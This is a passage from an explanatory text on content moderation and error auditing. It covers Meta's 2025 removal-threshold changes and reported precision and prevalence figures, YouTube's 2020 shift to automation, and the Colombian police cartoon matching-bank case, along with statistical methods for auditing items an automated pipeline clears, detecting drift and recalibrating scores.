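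Prevalence is related to the cleared-item error rate, but it measures how much harm reaches users and shows only indirectly whether a cut-off is in the right place. A violating post that nobody sees does not add to prevalence, while one that a million people see before a reviewer removes it adds a million views, even though the pipeline escalated it.

### Meta raises its threshold for removal

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, leaving aside its actions against large spam attacks. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes what the company then did in the United States:

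- It audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them.
- It gave other classifiers additional signals.
- It required more confidence before a removal, by raising the thresholds of automated systems and sometimes by adding layers of review.

For less severe violations, Meta also began to rely more on user reports before acting, so a report may now matter more than the score for these posts. The company was also using language models to take posts out of review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. A higher removal threshold tends to send reviewers more posts, while this filter sends them fewer, so the results can't be credited to the threshold alone.

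Meta reported that it had halved its US enforcement mistakes between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter, it had cut them by more than 75% "on a weekly basis", according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

These are reductions in the number of mistakes. Meta first reported its *precision*, the share of removals that are correct, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. By mid-2026 it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

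An estimated one or two in ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, which is a precision of 80% to 90%. Precision has therefore improved much less than the 75% drop in mistakes might suggest, but the figures are compatible if Meta now removes far fewer posts. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it cuts mistakes by 75%, to about 38, and one removal in ten is still wrong, it now removes only about 375 posts. The real change may be quite different, because the 75% figure is for the United States and the precision figures are global. Meta did report acting on less content across a range of policy areas.

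An overall precision figure can also hide low precision for one type of harm. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of Facebook content each quarter for spam, but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with only 60%, overall precision would still be 91%. Meta therefore estimates precision separately for each type of harm when it counts wrongful removals.

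### A yardstick that moved with the policy

A platform can get very high precision by removing only the most blatant posts, so precision has to be read together with prevalence. Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas after January 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was different:

| Quarter | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
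| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes to reduce mistakes (in Q2), then largely reviewer training and workflow (in Q3) |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported share roughly tripled in a year and a half. The new policy caused part of the increase, as Meta acknowledged, and world events caused part. But in the third quarter of 2025, the company attributed the rise largely to better training and new workflows for reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. It gave the same reason for increases in measured nudity on both platforms and in bullying on Facebook.

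Better labelling can have a large effect on measured prevalence when violations are rare. Suppose 0.10% of views are of violating content. Reviewers recognise 80% of it and wrongly label 0.01% of the harmless views as violating, so measured prevalence is 0.09%. After training, they recognise 95%, which raises measured prevalence by a sixth, to 0.105%, although the true rate is still 0.10%.

Meta's explanation is plausible, and the company had used it before it changed its policy. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta attributed a rise in the same category to better training of the people who label samples. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it gave the same explanation for nudity on Instagram, where the measured share rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025.

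Meta loosened enforcement and changed its labelling in the same year, and outsiders can't tell from the published ranges how much each change contributed. Meta could separate the two effects by having the newly trained reviewers relabel the previous quarter's sample. Any difference from the old labels would be due to the reviewers, since the posts would be the same.

### What critics made of the change

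Meta justified the new thresholds by saying its systems had grown too complex and were restricting too many people who had done nothing wrong. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta recognised the mistakes caused by automated flagging, some of which had reportedly suppressed LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, not just to contested US political topics.

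Others expected much more harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement "could be halted" in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. It made this projection in the first months of Meta's policy. Meta's later figures show more exposure in some categories but no general collapse. Social Media Today described the result as a trade-off in which more people see harmful posts that Meta's systems could have detected.

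In April 2025, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised concerns in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not made public what human rights checks it had done, if any. The Board asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects across the world, especially in countries in crisis. Global prevalence can't show this. If a country accounts for 1% of all views and its prevalence doubles from 0.10% to 0.20%, the global figure rises by 0.001 percentage points, far less than the width of Meta's published ranges.

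On the same day, the board ordered Meta to remove three posts from the UK riots of summer 2024 that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims. Meta had left them up and had been slow to start its crisis measures. The posts predate the new policy, so they show that Meta was already missing serious violations while removing too many harmless posts.

### YouTube lowers the bar in 2020

YouTube had moved in the opposite direction five years earlier. When the COVID-19 pandemic sent reviewers home, YouTube had far too few people for the middle band. It could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check or let software remove more posts without review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to remove too much rather than too little. In normal times, reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged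 each quarter.

Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, more than twice as many as in the first. Removals more than tripled in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where the company deliberately accepted lower accuracy. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

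The doubled success rate is good evidence that the software was making more mistakes, but it doesn't give the error rate. Reinstated videos were only 1.4% of all removals, but more than 97% of removals were not appealed, and nobody knows how many of those were also wrong. Uploaders who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so it is unlikely that half of all removals were wrong. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the company changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, which makes comparisons with earlier years less certain.

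YouTube limited the damage by generally not giving strikes (marks against the author's account) for removals that no person had reviewed, and by putting extra staff on appeals. It was also open about making the change because it was short of reviewers, and it published the effect on appeals.

### A cartoon in the matching bank

Appeals correct a moderation pipeline only if someone uses them to change the rule that caused the mistake. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case in which nobody used appeals this way.

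Meta keeps *matching banks*, which are collections of images and videos that reviewers have already judged. Its software converts each item into a string of data called a hash and uses the hash to find the same item elsewhere on the platform. Depending on the bank, the software may delete every match without human review. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations, even though two reviewers were supposed to agree on each entry. In January 2022, the software matched the user's post to the bank and removed it.

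The user appealed and lost, because Meta decided the cartoon broke a different rule. In total, 215 people appealed against removals of the image, and 210 won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the image stayed in the bank, so the software could keep deleting other copies. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but the company had still not reviewed the image when the board took up the case a month later. Meta then accepted the cartoon broke none of its rules and reversed the remaining removals.

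Meta's threshold had nothing to do with this. One wrong judgement became a rule that applied to every copy, and the rule stayed in place even after 210 correct judgements. Meta also has banks of harmless content that its systems leave alone. If a reviewer put a harmful image in one of those, the mistake would be harder to find because no author would appeal.

The Oversight Board recommended automatic re-review of images with many successful appeals, time limits for removing wrong entries, and published error rates for the banks. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022) that some teams already removed heavily appealed items within 48 hours. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals. It declined to publish the error rates, arguing that a mistake at one step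 may be corrected at the next and that such figures would mislead without context. The precision figures it began publishing in 2025 cover most of its enforcement but don't show how the banks perform.

### Recalibrating many classifiers at once

Meta has many classifiers, each for a particular kind of violation, and their scores aren't comparable. A score of 0.8 for nudity may be far more reliable than 0.8 for hate speech, and which classifier is most reliable changes as users find new ways around the rules. At first, Meta gave each type of violation a fixed share of its reviewers. It then moved to a single general model, which was more accurate overall but less precise on specific violations and slow to pick up new trends.

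Avadhanula and colleagues describe the system that replaced it. It uses a *bandit algorithm*, a method that balances acting on what it has learned against trying things to learn more. For each post, it computes

predicted severity = the largest value of (β + u) × x over all classifiers

Here x is a classifier's score for the post. The multiplier β comes from comparing past scores in the same range with the severity reviewers found. The margin u reflects uncertainty about β and shrinks as reviewers label more posts in that range.

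Suppose an established hate-speech classifier gives a post a score of 0.8. Its β is 0.5 and its margin u is close to zero, so the predicted severity is 0.4. A new classifier gives another post the same score. Its β is only 0.3, but its u is 0.4 because reviewers have checked few of its posts. The predicted severity is 0.56, so the second post ranks higher. If reviewers then find little wrong with such posts, u might fall to 0.05, and the predicted severity of similar posts would drop to 0.28. The system therefore tests a new classifier quickly without relying on it for long.

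After the final of the European Championship, racist comments about black footballers spread, using emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Meta staff wrote a rule for those emojis in discussions of football, and the algorithm learned from reviews how much weight to give the rule.

The system updates its estimates every five minutes. It gives each label less weight with every hour and eventually drops it, so the calibration follows recent behaviour. A post's place in the queue depends on both its predicted severity and how fast its expected audience is growing.

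In a test in August 2021, reviewers handled about 964,000 jobs chosen by the new system and 1.18 million chosen by the old one. The new system raised *integrity value*, which combines the severity of a violation with the views it would have received, by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewers' time a year to match the 13% gain. Integrity value counts only posts that went to reviewers, so the test shows that the queue improved but doesn't measure how much harm stayed outside it.

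The escalation criteria are updated every five minutes, so they can change 288 times a day without anyone deciding on a particular change. Meta's engineers chose to let the criteria change this way, and they can trace why a post was flagged to the classifier responsible. But the algorithm treats reviewers' labels as correct. If reviewers became more lenient towards one kind of violation, the calibration would soon give those posts less priority, just as if the violation had become less common.

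### Deferring to a congested queue

Lykouris and Weng start from two weaknesses of fixed cut-offs. Such cut-offs sometimes overwhelm reviewers and sometimes leave them idle, because reviewers' availability and the flow of posts vary. Also, an average score doesn't show how much the posts behind it differ.

A platform might have two types of post, with harm measured per day and benefit counted as negative harm. Half of type A posts do a harm of 1 and the other half a benefit of 1, so they average 0, on the borderline between keeping and removing. One in ten type B posts does a harm of 30 and the rest do a benefit of 6, so they average −2.4 and look safe. But if the platform keeps every type B post, the harmful ones do an expected harm of 3 a day per type B post kept. For type A, the expected loss is only 0.5 per post whether the platform keeps or removes them. Reviewers are therefore much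 more useful on type B, which a cut-off based on average harm might never send them.

Lykouris and Weng propose escalating a post when

a × r × ℓ > number of posts of the same type already waiting

In this rule, r is the expected daily loss from the better of the two automatic decisions, ℓ is the number of days people will keep seeing the post, and a is a weight that the platform chooses. If a is 1 and posts last ten days, the pipeline escalates type A while fewer than 5 such posts are waiting, and type B while fewer than 30 are. As in Wang and Rachev's model, the more posts are waiting, the higher the expected loss must be for the pipeline to escalate another. When a reviewer becomes free, the pipeline picks from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

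The rule's average loss relative to an idealised policy with the same limits on review capacity provably grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays in circulation. If posts circulate for 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on this loss becomes ten times higher. Relying on software alone or sending every post to human reviewers can do 100 times worse.

The rule depends on r, which the platform has to learn from reviews. Lykouris and Weng argue that adding a margin for uncertainty, as Meta's system does, is not enough, because the margin accounts for how much a review might help with the current post but not for how the label will improve decisions about similar posts later. They therefore add a second queue for posts whose labels would be most informative. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it never holds more than one, so that these reviews don't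 use up the team's time.

Their model assumes that reviewers are always right and that the harm caused by each type of post follows a fixed pattern. It allows the number of posts to change from hour to hour, but not for a harmless emoji to take on a harmful meaning. Meta designed its system to handle that kind of change by discounting old labels every hour, but its published test kept the number of reviewers fixed. A platform that faces new tactics and a changing number of reviewers would need elements of both approaches.

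*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) treats the whole platform as a feedback loop, in which a controller combines several kinds of intervention and adjusts them as conditions change. In simulations, the controller produced the lowest overall losses in two scenarios and helped the platform recover from an outside shock.

### Meta's move towards AI review

Meta is changing who reviews content in the middle band. In March 2026, it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported that Meta will also rely less on outside vendors for this work.

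According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and moves to AI-first enforcement only when the system has consistently done better than existing methods in all its tests. In early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages.

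People will still write the policies, evaluate the systems, and handle the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final appeals against the loss of an account. An ordinary borderline post, which used to be the typical case for human review, may therefore no longer qualify for it, even though the written rules on what users may post stay the same.

The new systems may already have reduced some harm. Meta credits language models with lowering the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta announced in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so the measurement method may have changed again between the two figures. If the models that enforce a policy and the models that label the samples miss the same kind of post, those posts stay on the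 platform and are not counted in the measured prevalence. Meta could check for this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's label.

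## Measuring what the pipeline wrongly clears

After the company launched instant transfers, its missed errors rose from 400 to 645 a day, while the queue looked slightly better. Reviewers can notice the rise only by checking items that the pipeline cleared. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, for filters in general, reviewing only the items a filter selects can never put a useful limit on what it misses. Deng proved the same result for payments.

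An *audit sample* is a set of cleared items that the company draws at random, with a known probability of selecting each one, and reviews as if the pipeline had escalated them. Meta's prevalence samples work on the same principle. The first 500 items of the morning would not be a suitable sample, because they may differ from the afternoon's items.

### How many items it takes

Suppose the company audits 500 cleared items a day. Auditors would find about two errors a day at the original cleared-item error rate of 0.41%, and about three at the 0.66% rate after the launch. But at the old rate, one day in three would have three or more errors by chance, so a single day's count can't show whether the rate has changed. Over 20 days, auditors would review 10,000 items and find about 41 errors at the old rate or 66 at the new one. At the old rate, the count would rarely exceed 54 by chance, so 66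 errors would be good evidence of a change.

The 10,000 reviews cost $20,000, far less than the 245 extra missed errors, which cost $9,800 a day, or $196,000 by the time the audit is complete. The team has room for 1,000 extra reviews a day, so it could finish the audit in ten days for the same $20,000. If the company then builds a score that works as well on transfers as on everything else, it saves $4,900 a day and recovers the cost of the audit in just over four days.

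If the true error rate is p, the chance that auditors find no errors in a sample of n items is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the *rule of three*, which says that after n items without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If auditors check 500 items in a day and find no errors, the limit is 0.6%, or 582 missed errors a day, so the result can't rule out the 400 a day that the company started with. At that original rate, about one day in eight would produce a sample with no errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, auditors need about 3,000 items without an error.

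Choosing the items more cleverly doesn't remove the need to inspect many of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m or more errors among N excluded items requires inspecting on the order of N/m items, even if each item is chosen using the results so far. To rule out 100 or more errors among 97,000 cleared items with 95% confidence, an auditor using a plain random sample must inspect about 2,860 items and find no errors. Any other method that succeeds 95% of the time when there are no errors must inspect at least about 870 on average. The proof requires no assumptions about the score. An auditor who assumes the score is somewhat reliable can inspect fewer items, but the result then depends on that assumption.

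### Which items to draw

Sampling every cleared item with the same probability is the simplest design. But most of the reviews then go to items with very low scores, where errors are rare, so it is tempting to sample riskier items more heavily. The company then has to correct for this, by counting each error it finds as 1/π errors, where π is the probability with which it drew that item:

estimated errors = Σ 1/π_i, summed over the errors found

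Auditors can estimate the total number of errors by multiplying each error they find by the number of items that each sampled item in its band represents, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Suppose the company samples 200 of the 88,000 items that score under 1%, 140 of the 7,000 between 1% and 2.5%, and 160 of the 2,000 between 2.5% and 5%. Each sampled item then represents 440, 50 or 12.5 items, depending on its band. If auditors find one, two and six errors in the three bands, the estimate is 440 + 100 + 75, or 615 errors. Without the weights, nine errors in 500 items would suggest 1,746 errors in 97,000. But if the sample had not included the one error in the lowest-scoring band, the weighted estimate would have been only 175.

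The next table compares three ways to allocate 500 reviews a day for 20 days at launch, when the true number of missed errors is 400 a day. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true number.

| | Uniform | Slight tilt | Strong tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reviews, scores under 1% | 454 | 390 | 200 |
| Daily reviews, 1% to 2.5% | 36 | 76 | 140 |
| Daily reviews, 2.5% to 5% | 10 | 34 | 160 |
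| Errors found in 20 days | 41 | 68 | 172 |
| Standard error of the estimate (errors a day) | 62 | 56 | 72 |

The strong tilt finds four times as many errors as uniform sampling but gives a worse estimate of the total. More than half of the missed errors, 220 of 400, are in the safest band, and the strong tilt takes most of the reviews away from that band. The best split improves on uniform sampling by only about a tenth. A company that wants examples for retraining may prefer the strong tilt, but one that wants to know the error rate among its cleared items should stay close to uniform.

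Dividing the items by type can help far more than dividing them by score. A uniform sample of 500 contains about 51 of the new transfers, with one or two errors among them. If the company draws 250 transfers a day, auditors find about seven errors on the first day, compared with one at the old error rate. For $500, the company learns in a day what would take weeks to learn from a uniform audit, and it also learns where the problem is. But it has to suspect the transfers first, which is a good reason to audit every new product separately for its first few weeks.

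Below-threshold testing, which U.S. Bank abandoned, is the extreme form of tilting by score, because it samples only items just below the cut-off. Checking the cut-off this way takes few reviews, since 200 items scored between 2.5% and 5% yield seven or eight errors at launch. But that band contains only 75 of the 400 missed errors, and the test can't find errors that the model scores as very safe. After the launch, a team that tested only this band would have seen nothing unusual, because nearly all of the bad transfers scored far below it.

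### The elusion test

Lawyers have used audit samples of this kind for years. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and often finds them with search terms or a trained classifier. The documents the search doesn't select are called the null set. In an *elusion test*, reviewers read a random sample of the null set and count the relevant documents in it. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which is the same as the cleared-item error rate. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a ruling in which a court found the test "both reasonable and proportional".

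The usual sample is about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the number to a calculation for 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points, and calls the result "an odd fixation on the number 2399". A two-point margin is of little use when the rate being measured is a fraction of a point. The margin narrows at low rates, but at 0.41% it is still about a quarter of a point, so the sample can't reliably distinguish 0.41% from 0.66%.

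A patent dispute between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, shows how people misread these results. The court appointed an expert, Philip Favro, to settle their arguments about emails. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro recounts that Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By July 2023 the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 70 to 2,000.

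O2COOL then proposed a new search term, which found 28 documents in the null set, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro wrote that the 0.08% "may therefore be 'misleading'" and ordered Deal Genius to review another 50 documents. The order was sensible, since reading 50 documents takes little time. The doubt about the sample was less well founded. The sample contained one document in 246, and a sound sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. A targeted search is a much better way to find errors than a random sample, which is used to estimate how many there are.

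A low elusion rate can also mislead when relevant documents are rare to begin with, as Favro notes. Favro gives 2% as an example of a benchmark parties might agree on. The company in the running example would meet it without reviewing anything, because only 1% of its outputs are wrong. Its actual elusion rate of 0.41% sounds excellent, but the pipeline misses 40% of all errors.

To estimate the share of errors it catches, the company needs to know how many it found and how many it missed. If reviewers are always right, it found 600 a day in the queue. The audit found 41 errors in 10,000 items, which puts the 95% upper limit on missed errors at about 516 a day. On those figures, the pipeline catches at least 600 of 1,116 errors, or 54%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that relying on an elusion sample alone can overestimate this share, and recommends also sampling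 documents that people have already reviewed. In a review pipeline, that would expose errors that reviewers approved by mistake.

### When auditors are wrong

All of these calculations treat the auditors' verdicts as correct. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven teams that independently reviewed the same 28,000 legal documents. All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the documents, marking 9% relevant and 34% not relevant. Unanimity is a strict test, and pairs of teams agreed more often, but no pair stood out as clearly right.

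When errors are rare, false alarms do the most damage to an audit. Suppose auditors catch 90% of the errors and wrongly flag 0.5% of the good items. Among 10,000 cleared items, they find 37 of the 41 errors and flag another 50 items that are fine. The audit then reports a rate of 0.87%, more than twice the true one. If the company knows the auditors' hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, it can correct for them:

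true rate = (reported rate − F) / (H − F)

Here (0.87% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) gives back 0.41%. But a small mistake in F changes the result a lot. If the company believed F was 0.7%, it would get 0.19% instead. It is safer to have a senior reviewer check all 87 flagged items, which costs $174 and removes most of the false alarms.

The errors that auditors miss are harder to count, because nobody flags them. *Double review* gives an estimate. Two auditors independently review the same 10,000 items, and the senior reviewer removes the false alarms. Suppose the first auditor found 33 real errors, the second found 30, and 25 of these were the same. The first auditor therefore caught 25 of the second's 30, or 83%. If that also holds for the errors the second auditor missed, the total is about

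33 × 30 / 25 ≈ 40

The two auditors found 38 different errors between them, so an estimated two escaped both. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because the auditors then miss the same ones. In that case, a high overlap only shows that both auditors find the easy errors.

A second full review costs another $20,000. Planting 200 known errors among the audit items costs $400 and measures the hit rate to within about four percentage points, but the estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

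Only about one cleared item in 240 is wrong, so auditors also work in the conditions that made people miss rare targets in the laboratory. The company can reduce this problem by mixing the 500 audit items into the ordinary queue without marking them or showing their scores. Errors then remain common, at about 17% of the items reviewers see, and reviewers apply the same criterion to cleared and escalated items.

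### Checking the results every day

A company that audits continuously has to decide when a run of bad results justifies an alarm. Factories have long used *control charts* for this. On the simplest kind, an engineer plots the number of errors found each day and draws a limit three standard deviations above the average. The company finds an average of 2.1 errors a day, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the alarm goes off at seven. By chance alone, this happens about once in 190 days. After the error rate rises to 0.66%, the alarm takes an average of 19 days to go off.

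A *cumulative sum chart* is faster because it adds up small excesses. If x is the number of errors found today, the engineer calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + x − 2.6)

At the old rate, the sum keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate, it grows by about 0.7 a day. With a limit of about 7, the chart gives false alarms about as rarely as the simpler chart but detects the rise in about ten days.

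Many teams have no such rule and keep looking at the results until something seems wrong or a sample looks good enough. Both habits are misleading. Suppose the rate has risen to 0.66% and an engineer accepts any sample of 500 with two errors or fewer. A single sample passes 36% of the time, but if the engineer keeps drawing samples until one passes, the chance of getting a pass within five tries is 89%. Lewis and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in legal review. If a team stops as soon as a sample of ten relevant documents suggests that it has found half of all relevant ones, it has found only about 45% on average.

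Repeated checks also cause false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated sequences of up to 1,000 observations and calculated an ordinary confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. Checking once gave that error rate, but checking after every new observation soon raised the chance of at least one false alarm above 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the planned checks solves the problem but makes the test much slower to detect a real change.

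Their alternative is a *confidence sequence*, a set of limits that holds at all times at once. Before deployment, the company calculates an upper limit U on the normal error rate, and chooses a tolerance ε for increases too small to matter. As each audit result comes in, it calculates a lower limit L_t on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the company picks in advance, such as 5%, however often anyone checks. This holds however the data change, including when they drift slowly, and even if the labels arrive late, but the margin at any given moment is wider than it would be for a test planned for that moment.

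The test tracks errors, so harmless changes in the inputs don't trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Only shifting the digits sideways, which looks like the mildest distortion to a person, consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm. When they added fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently caused enough errors for an alarm.

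The average since the start of monitoring reacts slowly to a late change. If the company has 100 days at 0.41% followed by 20 days at 0.66%, the average rises only to about 0.45%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test every day and raising an alarm when any of them does. This eventually produces false alarms, but if each test has a 0.5% chance of one, they are at least 200 days apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method for the same problem that, on average, detects more harmful changes sooner.

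Recent work tries to get more out of each human label. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model label a large number of items and use a few human labels to correct its bias. In the simplest version,

estimate = model's rate on the unlabelled items + (people's rate − model's rate on the items people reviewed)

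Suppose a language model flags 1.0% of 20,000 cleared items. On another 500 items that people also reviewed, it flags six (1.2%) and the people find three errors (0.6%). The estimated error rate among cleared items is 1.0% + 0.6% − 1.2%, or 0.4%. The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the language model is poor, because the human labels correct for its errors, but a poor model brings little gain in speed.

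So far, adding model labels to human labels has only modestly sped up detection. Zhang and colleagues used one human label and 15 model labels at each step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only human labels did so at about step 800. In a test with a language model that answered exam questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. Most of the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many companies would accept.

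### Monitoring without labels

Because human labels cost money and true outcomes arrive late, many companies also watch the inputs and scores, which are available immediately. The most common measure is the *population stability index*, or PSI. An analyst divides the scores, or the values of one input, into bands and compares each band's share of items now (a) with its share at the start (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

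A PSI above 0.2 usually counts as a warning. Suppose nearly all of the company's new transfers score under 1%. With the five score bands used earlier, the launch gives a PSI of about 0.001, so nobody watching the PSI would notice it. A chart of transaction types would show it at once, because a tenth of the items are of a new type. Such monitoring works only if someone has chosen the right thing to watch.

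*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested four such monitors on 1.37 million loans that Lending Club made from 2008 to 2018. A simple model, trained on the 2008 loans, predicted which borrowers would default. The monitors tracked the model's scores, six inputs such as income and loan amount, and two measures of the model's uncertainty. The PSI of the inputs was already 0.51 in 2009, about twice the study's limit of 0.25, and from 2012 all four monitors were above their limits every year. The default rate rose from 13% to 27% by 2017, so something had changed. But a company can't use an alarm that is always on to decide when to act, and one that retrains its model regularly would have to compare each year with a more recent year than 2008.

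Solozobov then altered the data from 2009 onwards in three ways: adding noise to some inputs, adding the same noise and reversing up to 20% of the outcomes, and reversing up to 25% of the outcomes without changing the inputs. The first two alterations gave identical readings to each other in every year. The third gave identical readings to the unaltered data.

The companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, repeated the exercise with 590,540 online payments over 182 days. The model learned from the first 30 days, and three kinds of monitor tracked it over the next five 30-day periods. In the last scenario, Solozobov relabelled more and more of the frauds as legitimate payments. The table also gives the model's F1, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

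| Change to the data | Periods in which monitors detected it | F1, first period | F1, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Noise in the inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Noise and altered labels | 5 of 5 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Altered labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

The monitors detected the noise in the first period, when it had done no harm, and missed the change that made the model almost useless. A detection rate of 100% is therefore little help in judging whether an alarm deserves attention. The exact figures matter less than the zero in the last row, because the model was weak from the start and the changes were artificial.

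That zero follows from the mathematics, as Solozobov acknowledges. Each of these monitors is calculated from the inputs X, or from scores that the model computes from X. If the mix of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from it, even if the correct answers change. Suppose the company changes its refund policy and the AI system goes on writing the same letters. The letters that promise the old refund are now wrong, but the inputs, letters and scores look the same as before, so even a better algorithm couldn't detect the change from them.

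Some methods try to estimate the error rate itself without labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods, like Chow's calculation, rely on assumptions about the model's calibration. In their image test, the method without labels never raised an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* suggests other signals, such as disagreement between several models, customer complaints, and early outcomes. Disagreement is no help if all the models learned from the same outdated data. Complaints and early outcomes can show that the correct answers have changed, but only because they contain some information about those answers.

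Both papers conclude that companies still need regular checks against true labels. Label-free monitors can make those checks more efficient by showing where to look. When the chart of transaction types shows a new kind of transfer, the company can draw 250 of those transfers for review that day. For changes that don't affect the inputs, such as the new refund policy, it has to rely on the random part of the audit, so it should keep drawing that sample even when the charts show no change.

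## Resetting scores, cut-offs and reviewer standards

When an audit shows that the pipeline clears too many errors, the company can recalibrate the scores, change the cut-off or correct the reviewers' standard. Each repair can hide the need for another. Suppose every item has become twice as likely to be wrong while the scores have stayed the same. A supervisor lowers the cut-off from 5% to 2.5%, so the right items go to review again. Six months later, an engineer corrects the scores without knowing that the cut-off was lowered. An item that scores 2.5% now has a 2.5% risk of being wrong, so reviewing it costs $2 and saves $1. The company will review thousands of these items until someone raises the cut-off to 5% again.

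Lenient reviewers can hide a fault in the scores, because scores recalibrated on their verdicts will match those verdicts and still be too low.

### Recalibrating the scores

An engineer can correct scores without retraining the model, by converting each old score into a new one. *Platt scaling* does this with a smooth curve. The engineer collects items whose outcomes are known and finds the numbers a and b that best predict those outcomes from the old score s:

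ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b

Here p is the corrected probability. Changing b moves all the scores up or down, and changing a makes them more or less extreme. The best-fitting a is the calibration slope that Kopanitsa tracked in hospital systems. The slope for the intensive-care system averaged 0.71 after its first six months. With that slope and b at 0, a score of 5% becomes 11% and a score of 95% becomes 89%.

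Because the method estimates only two numbers, a few hundred items can be enough if several dozen of them are errors. The method fails when no such curve can describe how the scores are wrong, for example if they are too low around 3% but right everywhere else.

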